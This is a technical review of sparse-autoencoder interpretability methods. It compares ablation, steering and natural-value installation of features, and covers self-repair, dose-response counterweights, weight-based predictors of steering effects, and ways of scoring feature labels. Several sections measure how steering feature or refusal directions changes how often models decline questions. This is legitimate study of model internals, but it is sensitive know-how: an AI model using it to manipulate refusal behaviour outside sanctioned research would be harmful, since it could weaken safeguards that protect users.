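Suppose three features each add 2 to the margin between an answer and its strongest alternative, and everything else in the context adds −1. The margin is 5, so the model gives that answer. Ablating one feature lowers the margin to 3, which doesn't change the answer, but ablating all three lowers it to −1, and the model gives a different one. In a context where none of the three is active, the margin starts at −1, and adding one of them raises it to 1, so the model gives the answer.

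Each feature is therefore sufficient and none is necessary. But this result appears only because the researcher recorded which answer the model gave. Adding or removing a feature changes the logit margin by 2 either way.

Feature absorption can also make amplifying and ablating a feature give different results. SAE training penalises extra active features, so a feature for the word "snake" may also encode the fact that the word starts with S. A general feature for words that start with S then stays off on "snake", even though it fires on "sand". Ablating the general feature on "snake" changes nothing because its value is already 0, but amplifying it there could still make the model favour words that start with S.

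### Saturation and large edits

Removing a feature and adding one can change the margin by the same amount but change the probability by very different amounts. With only two possible answers, a margin of 5 gives the preferred answer a probability of 99.3%. Removing one of the three features above lowers the margin to 3 and the probability to 95.3%, a loss of 4 points. Adding one where the margin is −1 raises the margin to 1 and the probability from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 points.

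Saturation can also hide the effect of amplification. At a margin of 5, adding another 2 raises the probability by only about 0.6 percentage points, while ablating all three features lowers it by 72. Units inside the model with a ceiling or floor can hide the effect on logits in the same way.

A large edit can also produce an effect that ablation cannot detect. Suppose a feature's value z runs from 0 to 4 on natural text, and the only later unit that takes it as input computes ReLU(z − 10). Ablating the feature leaves the unit at 0, but clamping the feature to 20 sets the unit to 10. This is a simple case of the hidden pathways described earlier. Ablation gives the correct result for natural text, where the feature never activates the unit.

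### Later layers that compensate

When a researcher removes one part of a model, later parts sometimes make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and prompts about facts such as which sport a player plays. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the score of the model's top answer more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. The compensation was partial on average, but it made ablation a poor guide to how much a layer contributes.

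Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit through the unembedding matrix, excluding any effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 0.5, and replacing the head's output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head with a positive direct effect sometimes raised the logit.

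By one estimate, the final normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation scales up what remains. For example, if the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale rises by 2%, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Doubling the head's output would have the reverse effect. If the scale fell by 2%, the new logit would be 0.98 × 15.5 = 15.19, a rise of 0.19. This kind of compensation weakens both edits about equally, so it cannot explain a gap between their effects. A gap requires something that responds differently to removing the signal than to amplifying it, such as a backup component that switches on when the signal disappears.

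In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for such a switch in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and one or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. They moved the neurons from their value on a statement (dose 1) through the midpoint (dose 0) to their value on its partner (dose −1) and beyond. At each dose, they measured the contribution of 81 later components to the verdict.

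For 68 of the 81, the contribution depended reliably on the dose, and it followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

Of these components, 52 had a negative slope γ, meaning they opposed the neurons' signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after the signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen, rather than following a line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the counterweights were already opposing the signal in the unedited model, and that removing the signal also removes this opposition, so nothing is repaired.

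Suppose a feature adds 5 to the model's output score, and a second component that responds to the feature subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If both effects scale with the feature's strength, removing the feature changes the total by −3 and doubling it changes the total by +3 (10 − 4 = 6), so the two edits agree. But if the second component can never subtract more than 3, steering the feature to five times its natural strength gives 25 − 3 = 22, while proportional scaling would give 15. Strong steering would then overstate the feature's effect at its natural strength.

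It is not yet known whether counterweights have such a ceiling. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off when they pushed the signal well past its value on the partner statement, but they never raised it above its natural value. They studied a single judgement task and chose later components whose output directions favour or suppress words about truth. Outside that task, they tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and seven of the ten heads their edit could reach followed the same law.

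Their dose scale also shows that setting a value to zero is a different edit for different inputs. If m is the midpoint of the two natural values and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own, setting the activation to v is a dose of

2(m − v) / Δ

If the natural values are 5 and 0, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −1, the same as copying the partner's value. If they are 5 and 3, setting it to zero is a dose of −4, far outside the range of −1 to +1 spanned by the natural values. Likewise, ablating an SAE feature that is active on both inputs removes what the inputs share as well as what distinguishes them.

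### Testing a feature at the values the model produces

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, built a set of tests on this principle. They separate four claims that researchers often conflate.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What Che and Li require |
|---|---|---|
| Association | the feature separates two groups of inputs | the same separation on new inputs |
| Control | steering at one strength changes the behaviour | a predicted effect at a verified value, compared with the natural range |
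| Sufficiency | installing the feature has some effect | the fraction of the natural difference that installation reproduces |
| Use | removing the feature has some effect | the fraction of the natural difference that depends on the feature |

The tests for sufficiency and use need pairs of inputs. The target input c₁ shows the behaviour more than the comparison input c₀ does. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the feature has the value z. The natural contrast D is the average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀). Then:

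- Installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / D
- Natural-value removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / D

Installation sets the feature in the comparison input to its value in the target input, and natural-value removal does the reverse. A result of 1 means changing the feature alone accounts for the whole natural difference.

The third test, downstream rescue, starts by editing an earlier layer of the target run so that both the feature and the behaviour change. It then restores the feature's natural value while leaving the earlier edit in place. If U is the behaviour after the earlier edit and R is the behaviour after restoring the feature,

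- Downstream rescue = average of [R − U] / average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − U]

Removal and rescue fail in different circumstances. In the toy model with a threshold of 2, removing A changes nothing because B is still there, but if the earlier edit sets both features to 0, restoring A brings the behaviour back. With a threshold of 4, removing A stops the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the two fractions as the strength of use. This guards against missing a feature that the model uses, but it also tends to push the result up because both estimates are noisy.

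### A feature that steers well and carries little

Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found two SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. One is more active when the model knows the person, place, film or song named in the prompt, and the other is more active when it doesn't. Steering with the unknown-entity feature makes the instruction-tuned model decline to answer questions, so "makes the model say it doesn't know" looks like a good output label.

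Che and Li confirmed that the features distinguish known from unknown entities and that steering changes how often the model declines to answer. On 800 new entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature with 0.745. (AUROC is the chance that the feature ranks a random pair of known and unknown names correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at a strength of 400 raised the share that the model declined from 33.0% to 79.0%, an increase of 46.0 points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). A language model classified the responses, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. The original study's string matching would have put the steered rate at 92%.

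The dose study set the same feature to a chosen value at the last token of the entity's name. On the unedited questions, the feature's score before the SAE's cut-off had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The natural target was 15.5, near the 95th percentile, and the high target was 117.8, the value the published steering reaches.

| Condition | Questions declined | Change from unedited |
|---|---|---|
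| Unedited | 37.0% | |
| Natural target (15.5) | 38.5% | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| High target (117.8) | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The two targets differed by 10.5 points (6.4 to 14.6). Che and Li conclude that the feature clearly changes the behaviour only beyond its natural range.

However, the results do not show that the high target works through a different mechanism. It moves the median score by 113, while the natural target moves it by about 10.7. If the effect were proportional to the move, the natural target would add about 1.1 points, which is close to the 1.5 observed and well inside its interval. The simplest reading is that the feature has a weak effect at every strength and the published steering was very strong. The choice of tokens also matters. The published method edits every position from the entity's name to the end of the prompt and gained 46 points, while the same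 value at one token gained 12.

The small effect at the natural target probably isn't due to a weak edit. Adding one unit of this feature's decoder direction raises the feature's encoder score by only about 0.28, because the encoder vector and the decoder direction differ. Che and Li therefore added about 3.5 units of the direction for every unit of score they wanted, which changed the residual stream much more than an ordinary clamp would have.

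The test of the known-entity feature varied the entity's name instead of the steering strength. For example, the model answers questions about a game more accurately when the prompt uses the name *Battlefield Play4Free* than when it uses "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8) and raised the feature's value. Copying the whole residual stream vector at that token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0), while copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The information that improved accuracy was therefore at that token, but this feature did not carry it to the answer.

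A positive control tested whether an edit within the natural range can change behaviour at all. It used a dense refusal direction, fitted to prompts that differ only in whether they instruct the model to answer or refuse. Setting the activation along that direction to its average on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29.0 points (18 to 39) on 100 new prompts. This shows that edits within the natural range can change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the method would detect a single SAE feature with a modest role.

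### Opposite results for dense directions

Che and Li ran installation and removal on both entity features, and added rescue for dense known–unknown directions in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. Each dense direction is the difference between the means for known and unknown entities. They also tested a group of 147 SAE features for grammatical agreement. The figures are fractions of the natural contrast, with 95% intervals.

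| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
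| Agreement features, decoder update | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Agreement features, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |

In the Llama row, the model declined 299 of 400 questions about unknown entities and 120 of 400 about known ones, a difference of 179. Setting the direction to its unknown value in the known prompts raised refusals from 120 to 280, which is 160 of the 179, or 0.89. Setting it to its known value in the unknown prompts lowered refusals only from 299 to 287, which is 12 of the 179, or 0.07. The unknown value is therefore almost sufficient to produce the extra refusals, but removing it prevents few of them.

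Gemma showed the reverse pattern, with removing the direction accounting for 0.61 of the contrast and installing it for only 0.27. The toy model with a threshold of 4 showed the same pattern. The direction seems to matter in combination with something else that the known prompts lack.

The toy model with a threshold of 2 fits Llama less well. If other components carried the same information, removal should fail, as it did, but rescue should succeed, and Llama's rescue was only 0.26. The earlier edit may also have damaged something that the restored direction depends on, or later layers may have compensated. Che and Li suggest that compensation could make Llama's removal effect, and the rescues in both models, look smaller than the directions' real contribution.

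The Gemma results also make the unknown-entity feature look more effective. Even the dense direction installs only about a quarter of the contrast at that token, so the feature's 0.12 is nearly half of the dense direction's effect. The intervals are wide because there were only 148 pairs. They rule out that the feature carries most of the contrast, but they do not show that it carries none.

Testing a direction at one token can understate its role, as happened with the refusal direction from the positive control. Removing the direction's natural value at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 6 points (2 to 11), while installing the direction had raised them by 29 points. Ablating it at every layer and position lowered refusals by 45 points (35 to 55). The model probably has the same information in other places, which an edit at one place doesn't change.

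### A feature set that passes, and two ways to write its values

The strongest results came from the agreement features, which Marks and colleagues (2025) had identified in the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M. The task is to assign a higher logit to "is" after "The nurse" and to "are" after "The nurses". The behaviour is the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's, and this value differed by 7.32 between the two kinds of prompt. Nearly all the released test examples reused material from the training set, so Che and Li wrote 232 new pairs with different nouns.

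With the decoder update, installing the 147 features and removing them each accounted for about 95% of the contrast. Random feature sets, matched for number and firing frequency, changed the logit difference by only 0.28 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it does not show what any one feature does. The group also spans the outputs of all six layers. The last layer's output feeds directly into the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, so an edit there should change the logit difference between two verbs much more easily.

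The table has two rows for this group because a feature can be set to a value in more than one way. The decoder update is ordinary clamping, applied to every feature in the group. Running the encoder on the edited vector then does not give exactly the requested values, because the directions overlap and each encoder vector differs from its decoder direction. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the vector that makes the encoder return the requested values to within 0.001.

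The encoder-constrained update is far more accurate by the SAE's measure, but it did worse on behaviour. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal barely changed. Later layers receive only the residual stream, and two edits can produce the same encoder values while changing it in different ways.

Counting only how often the model preferred the right verb would have hidden the difference. After installation, it did so in 229 of the 232 pairs with the decoder update and in 230 with the encoder-constrained update. But the average error in the logit difference was 0.60 with the decoder update and 1.48 with the encoder-constrained one. Researchers who claim that "setting the feature to its natural value makes the model choose the singular verb" therefore have to say how they set it.

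### When single ablations show almost nothing

Researchers who ablate SAE features one at a time often find very small effects. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) ablated 300 features chosen because they were often active and correlated with whether the model's answer was right. Ablating one feature changed the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) by 0.0125 percentage points on average. The middle half of the changes ran from −0.005 to +0.028 points.

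Splitting could explain this, since other features might carry the same information. But steering with the most influential features together did not help either. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and calibration error rose by 0.14. If many features each carried part of one signal, steering with them together might have revealed it. But this test was weak because Miao and colleagues ranked the features by the effect of ablating each one alone, and these effects were so small that the ranking may be mostly noise.

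By contrast, a probe trained on the full activations cut calibration error by about half on average. This shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information, because the method adjusts the answer probabilities directly and leaves the activations unchanged.

Danilov and colleagues reached a similar result in a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents the default assistant, role-played personas and story characters. In a preliminary check, for which they give no numbers, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They suggest this may be because other features carry the same concept or because the model recovers the information from other tokens. They conclude that ablation understates a feature's role, and instead rely on steering at plus and minus twice the feature's peak activation.

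One argument for steering is that it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, so redundancy cannot hide the effect. Steering in both directions can also reveal connections that ablation would miss. For example, 11 features make text more literary when amplified. Steering them negatively removes the literary style and also brings back the assistant's manner, so the model comments on how it would play a character instead of playing it.

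Che and Li would accept these results only as evidence of control. The disagreement is about what a failed ablation means. Danilov and colleagues treat it as a false negative because they already believe the feature is tied to the behaviour. But if that belief rests on steering, the ablation result may be correct, and the feature may have no role in the behaviour on ordinary text.

Installing a feature at its natural value can help distinguish a feature that duplicates others from one the model doesn't use. A duplicate should still produce the behaviour when installed where the others are absent. An unused feature should have little effect whether it is installed or removed. A feature that carries only part of the signal is harder to classify. If three features shared a job equally and their effects added up, each would install about 0.33 of the contrast, which is just inside the interval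 for the unknown-entity feature. The next step would be to remove the whole group at natural values, much as Hoang and colleagues ablated all the features selected for a task together.

A control experiment by Danilov and colleagues supports part of each position. They steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths drawn from the real features' peaks. Between 40% and 72% of the random directions passed their test for a consistent effect on the generated text, so a recognisable effect from steering with a feature is weak evidence about that feature. The content of the effects distinguished real features from random directions better. Most random directions that passed had effects too varied to classify, and none brought out the assistant, whereas some real features did.

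They also ran a smaller-dose experiment on the features that link literary style and the assistant's manner. They added and subtracted the features' decoder directions at a quarter and half of the average peak activation of the features in their study, much closer to natural values. This still moved the model's internal state towards the personas in one direction and towards the assistant in the other, more than random SAE features of similar geometry did. The effect therefore does not depend on extreme doses. But they measured later activations, so this does not show whether edits of this size change the text, and the subtractions can still push activations outside their natural range.

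## Which features have stable effects, and whether that can be known in advance

Testing a feature at its natural values takes at least one extra model run per context, and a large SAE has tens of thousands or millions of features. It would therefore help to know in advance which features have an effect that one output label could describe. The SAE's weights may give some indication, because the residual stream carries part of every edit unchanged to the output. If a feature's decoder direction points at a few related tokens, part of the feature's effect should favour those tokens in every context.

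### Features that point at one cluster of tokens

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for such features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B without running the models on any text. They normalised each decoder direction, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and ranked the tokens by score. They then applied three tests to the top of the list:

- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens. It counts the single-character changes that turn one token into another, divides by the length of the longer token and subtracts the result from 1. "http" and "https" score 0.8, while "cold" and "ice" score 0.
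- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens, which are the vectors the model uses to represent them as input.
- Top-100 entropy is low when a few of the 100 highest-scoring tokens have most of the weight.

A feature passes if both similarities are high and the entropy is low. One feature that passed, in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top tokens.

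The cut-off for each test is the median value in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features passed all three tests in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama. These shares mostly reflect how strict the cut-offs are. In Gemma-2-2B, the share rises to 50.4% with cut-offs at the 25th percentile and falls to 9.9% at the 75th.

The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama, almost no features in the early layers pass, but over half of those in the last layer do. In Gemma, the share is high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so an early feature that represents the current input token probably passes as if it predicted that token.

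The tests also miss some features that a label could describe. A feature that promotes the names of many countries might fail the spelling test, and a feature that copies words from the prompt has no fixed cluster of tokens.

### The ablation check

To test whether the weights predict a feature's effects, Liu and Deng ablated 100 passing features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama. For each feature, they took the prompt that activates it most strongly, cut it off at the token where the activation peaks, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. They compared this with the change from ablating a feature that failed all three tests, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

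Removing the passing feature moved its top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the matched feature moved the same logit by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Removing it also changed the whole next-token distribution much more, so the gap is not only due to the token coming from the passing feature's own list.

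But the comparison does not fully control for the size of the edit, which is the activation value times the length of the decoder direction. Liu and Deng match features on length but not on activation value. The passing feature is at its peak activation on its strongest prompt, while the matched feature only has to be active there. In the Gemma-2-2B dictionary that Duan sampled, every decoder direction has the same length. If the same is true of the 9B dictionary, matching on length does not control for edit size at all.

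The results also give only the size of each logit change, but testing an output label such as "promotes words about cold" requires the sign, since removing the feature should lower those logits. The check uses one prompt per feature, so it provides little evidence about weaker activations or other contexts. Measuring signed changes on a few dozen prompts per feature would test the label much more directly.

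A feature that fails the tests may still affect the model. Liu and Deng also used the weights to find features that should strongly affect attention in the next layer. Ablating these features changed the predicted attention weights more than ablating matched features did, by median factors of 9 to over 2,000. Such a feature changes which earlier tokens the model draws on, so its effect on the output should depend on what those tokens are.

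### Predicting stability from cheap statistics

Duan tested whether such statistics can predict how consistent a feature's effect is. He took 300 features from each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. He added each feature's decoder direction once, at a strength of 1.0, to the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. The passages included some where the feature was very active, some chosen at random and some where it was barely active or inactive.

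He measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is the cosine-based score described earlier, which compares the logit effect in each context with the average effect. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the logit effect. Without this division, a stronger edit would have a higher collateral spread simply because it was stronger.

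The predictors require no steering:

- Decoder crowding is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
- The direct effect on logits is the decoder direction times the unembedding matrix, summarised by its overall size and by how far it concentrates on a few tokens.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features are active at the same time.

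Duan also included the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors and how often each feature is active. He fitted a linear model to these inputs and tested it on features left out of the fit. For signed stability, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.55 in GPT-2-small, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. The model predicted stability better than how often or how strongly a feature activates did alone. But a rank correlation of 0.5 still leaves most of the differences between features unexplained.

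### Whether the predictions pick out better features

In a more practical test, Duan trained the model on some features and used it to rank the others by how clean their effects should be, meaning high stability and low collateral spread. He then steered with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking on new text. The stability figures are the unsigned scores.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean | Collateral spread, predicted messy |
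|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability were significant in GPT-2-small and Pythia but not in Gemma or Llama. The differences in collateral spread were significant in GPT-2-small, Llama and Gemma, though tiny in Gemma. The GPT-2 ranking used only the geometry of the encoder and decoder vectors, while the other three used all the predictors except activation strength.

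Even where the ranking worked, the benefit was modest. In GPT-2-small, the predicted-clean features scored only 0.032 higher than randomly chosen features. In Pythia, the clean group also had larger logit effects than the messy group, so the two groups differed in more than stability.

For output labels, the low scores in Gemma and Llama matter more than the failure to rank features, because a better ranking helps little if almost no feature has a stable effect. Suppose a feature's effect in each context is the sum of a shared part and a part that is unrelated across contexts. The square of the stability score is then roughly the shared part's fraction of the effect's squared length. That fraction is about 77% for the clean group in Pythia and 37% in GPT-2-small, but at most about 5% for any group in the table for Gemma or Llama. The low fractions in Gemma agree with the finding of Hoang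 and colleagues that single-direction effects are rare at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

The signs of effects also vary in Gemma. The clean group's stability was 0.174 unsigned but 0.096 signed, so a substantial part of the apparent consistency came from effects with opposite signs. In GPT-2-small and Pythia, the signed and unsigned scores were the same to three decimals.

However, the Gemma scores may make the features look worse than they are, because Duan also compares raw logits, including shared shifts. The average effect in Gemma had a length of about 34, which is a typical change of only 0.07 per logit across the whole vocabulary, so small changes to irrelevant tokens could dominate the comparison.

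Another limit is the reliance on a single strength, 1.0. Duan also tried 0.5 and 2.0 in GPT-2-small, and the clean group's stability barely changed (0.603, 0.603 and 0.604). The small-step formula predicts this, since a small change in strength scales the effect without changing its direction. These tests don't cover strengths that visibly change the generated text, where the strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the context.

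### Why the best predictor differs between models

No single predictor was best in all four models. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2-small, where features with closer neighbours had more collateral spread (rank correlation 0.47). In Pythia, the size of the direct effect on logits best predicted collateral spread (0.39), and crowding best predicted low stability (−0.36). In Gemma, the length of the encoder vector was the best predictor. In Llama, the direct effect on logits best predicted collateral spread, and the length of the decoder direction best predicted signed stability.

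A statistic can rank features only if it varies between them. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma dictionaries, all sampled decoder directions have the same length, so length cannot predict which features have stable effects. In Llama, length varies by about a quarter of its average.

The type of SAE may also matter. The ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia are more crowded on average (0.39 and 0.37) than Gemma's (0.18) or Llama's (0.26). Gemma's SAE is a JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. Its average co-activation count is 459, compared with 35 to 54 for the others. Duan treats these differences as context and not as a tested cause, because the four settings differ in both model and SAE type, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

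Some predictors may also partly reflect the size of the edit. In Llama, a longer decoder direction makes a bigger edit at the same strength, and length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the logit effect. When Duan removed the part of signed stability explained by effect size and activation strength, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.15 for geometry alone and from 0.33 to 0.07 for the direct effect on logits. After the same adjustment, the full set of predictors still had a correlation of 0.37.

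Another experiment used the same Llama model and text but an SAE four times as wide. Stability and collateral spread were still predictable, but when used to screen features, the full set of predictors no longer significantly separated clean from messy ones. The direct effect on logits alone now separated them on stability (0.258 against 0.210). Which predictor is useful therefore depends partly on the SAE, so a researcher who moves to a new one has to steer with some of its features to find out which statistics work.

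### Crowding and the strength a feature needs

Crowding also helps predict how strongly a feature must be steered to have an effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measure crowding by neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. They define a feature's steering threshold as the lowest strength that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. For each condition, they chose 75 to 300 features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that affected the output when clamped. They then steered with each one at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts.

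| Model and layer | Depth | Features that reached the threshold | Rank correlation of density with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 88 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 73 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 73 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 54 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 300 of 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 of 300 | −0.22 |

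Negative correlations mean that crowded features needed less strength. The relationship disappeared in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where steering often broke the text. In Qwen3-8B it was near zero among the features that reached the threshold. Across the Gemma conditions and layer 15 of Llama, geometry distinguished features with a threshold of 3 or less from the rest with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82, but it could not predict the threshold's value. The strengths tested were also coarsely spaced. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 thresholds were 2, 3 or 5.

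Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between decoder directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, steering one at a strength of 3 also moves the activations by 0.9 along the other. When a feature's neighbours also promote refusal, these contributions add up and the feature crosses the threshold at a lower strength. As evidence, they report that the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones.

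The neighbours cannot themselves cause the steering effect, because they belong to the SAE and not to the model. Later layers receive h + αd, which would be the same if every neighbour were deleted from the dictionary. Density more likely reflects something in the model, such as many distinctions related to refusal being represented in that region. A simpler possibility is that the steered feature itself points towards refusal, and its neighbours do too because they are close to it. Comparing crowded and isolated features that are equally aligned with refusal would help separate these explanations.

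*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that features with similar representations are related in how effectively they steer a model. Its method adds features similar to those already selected and improves steering on several models and tasks.

A low threshold doesn't imply a stable effect. The refusal rate over 100 prompts rises by 10 points whether 10 prompts switch to refusal or 30 switch to refusal and 20 switch away. Crowding may make a feature both easier to steer and less consistent, given Duan's results in GPT-2-small and Pythia. Khan and colleagues leave side effects to future work, so nobody has yet tested ease of steering and consistency in the same features.

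### What still needs an intervention

Weights can be used to draw up a short list of candidate features and, for features that point at one cluster of tokens, to predict a specific effect on the output. They cannot confirm that this effect matters to the model's behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how often a model detects that researchers have steered it with a concept, using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The 200 features with the most positive direct effect on the logit of "Yes" had no measurable influence on detection, whether researchers ablated them in steered runs or copied their values into unsteered ones. Ablating fewer than 200 features with a negative direct effect cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

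Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the direct effect on answer letters as their last filter before intervening, which left 55 features for the main experiments. The inconsistent effects described earlier therefore came from features that had already passed a weight-based screen. A stricter screen that excluded features of mixed sign might have worked better.

Even a small intervention helps identify which features steer well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its tokens gave better steering than no selection in all three models tested. It also gave better steering than choosing by an earlier score of each feature's effect on the output.

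Hoang and colleagues require at least eight active contexts per feature, and even at that minimum, ablating each of the 65,536 features in one of their SAEs would take more than 500,000 edited runs. A researcher can reduce the number of runs by using the weights to choose a few hundred features and predict which tokens each should promote. The researcher then ablates each feature in contexts from across its natural range and checks whether those tokens' logits fall relative to the others. Amplifying the same features at a few strengths then shows how far the predictions hold beyond the activation values the model produces by itself.

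## Why output labels are harder to validate than input labels

Checking an input label is fairly routine because the SAE's encoder gives the feature's real activation on any text. To check an output label, a researcher must first choose an edit, a strength, a set of prompts and a readout, and those choices can determine the result.

### How researchers test an input label

Early work usually tested labels by simulation. A language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token of a held-out passage. The researcher then runs the passage through the model being studied and its SAE, and computes the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

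*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a judge model reads the label and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge model predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens.

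The evaluation covered more than 500 features, each scored on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. The activating passages were sampled evenly from weak to strong activation. The median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for random labels. Fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings of the labels (rank correlation 0.69).

A researcher can also write new text from the label and see whether the feature fires on it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of feature labels, describes as being about web development instructions. Text written from that description did not activate the feature, but text written from a narrower label, about the Dart programming language, activated it strongly.

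The judge or writer in these tests can make mistakes, but those mistakes don't change whether the feature fires on a given passage. One ordinary run of the model on that passage shows which features in the dictionary fire.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues found features whose effects are easier to describe than the text that activates them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but it has no simple input label. For such features they write an output label and test it by steering:

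1. They sample 40 passages of 64 tokens in which the feature fires, spread evenly from weak to strong peak activations, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires. Ten passages are for writing the label and 30 for scoring it.
2. They add a multiple of the decoder direction at the last token of the passage and at every token the model then writes. A search finds the multiple that changes the model's next-token probabilities by a chosen amount.
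3. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sees which tokens gained the most probability on the ten passages and writes a short label.
4. For each of the other 30 passages, the steered model and the unsteered model each write up to eight tokens. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B then reads each text, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the label as the next words.

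The score is the average log-probability of the label after steered text minus the average after unsteered text. If the judge gives the label a probability of 0.002 after a steered text and 0.0005 after the unsteered one, the difference for that pair is log 4, or about 1.4.

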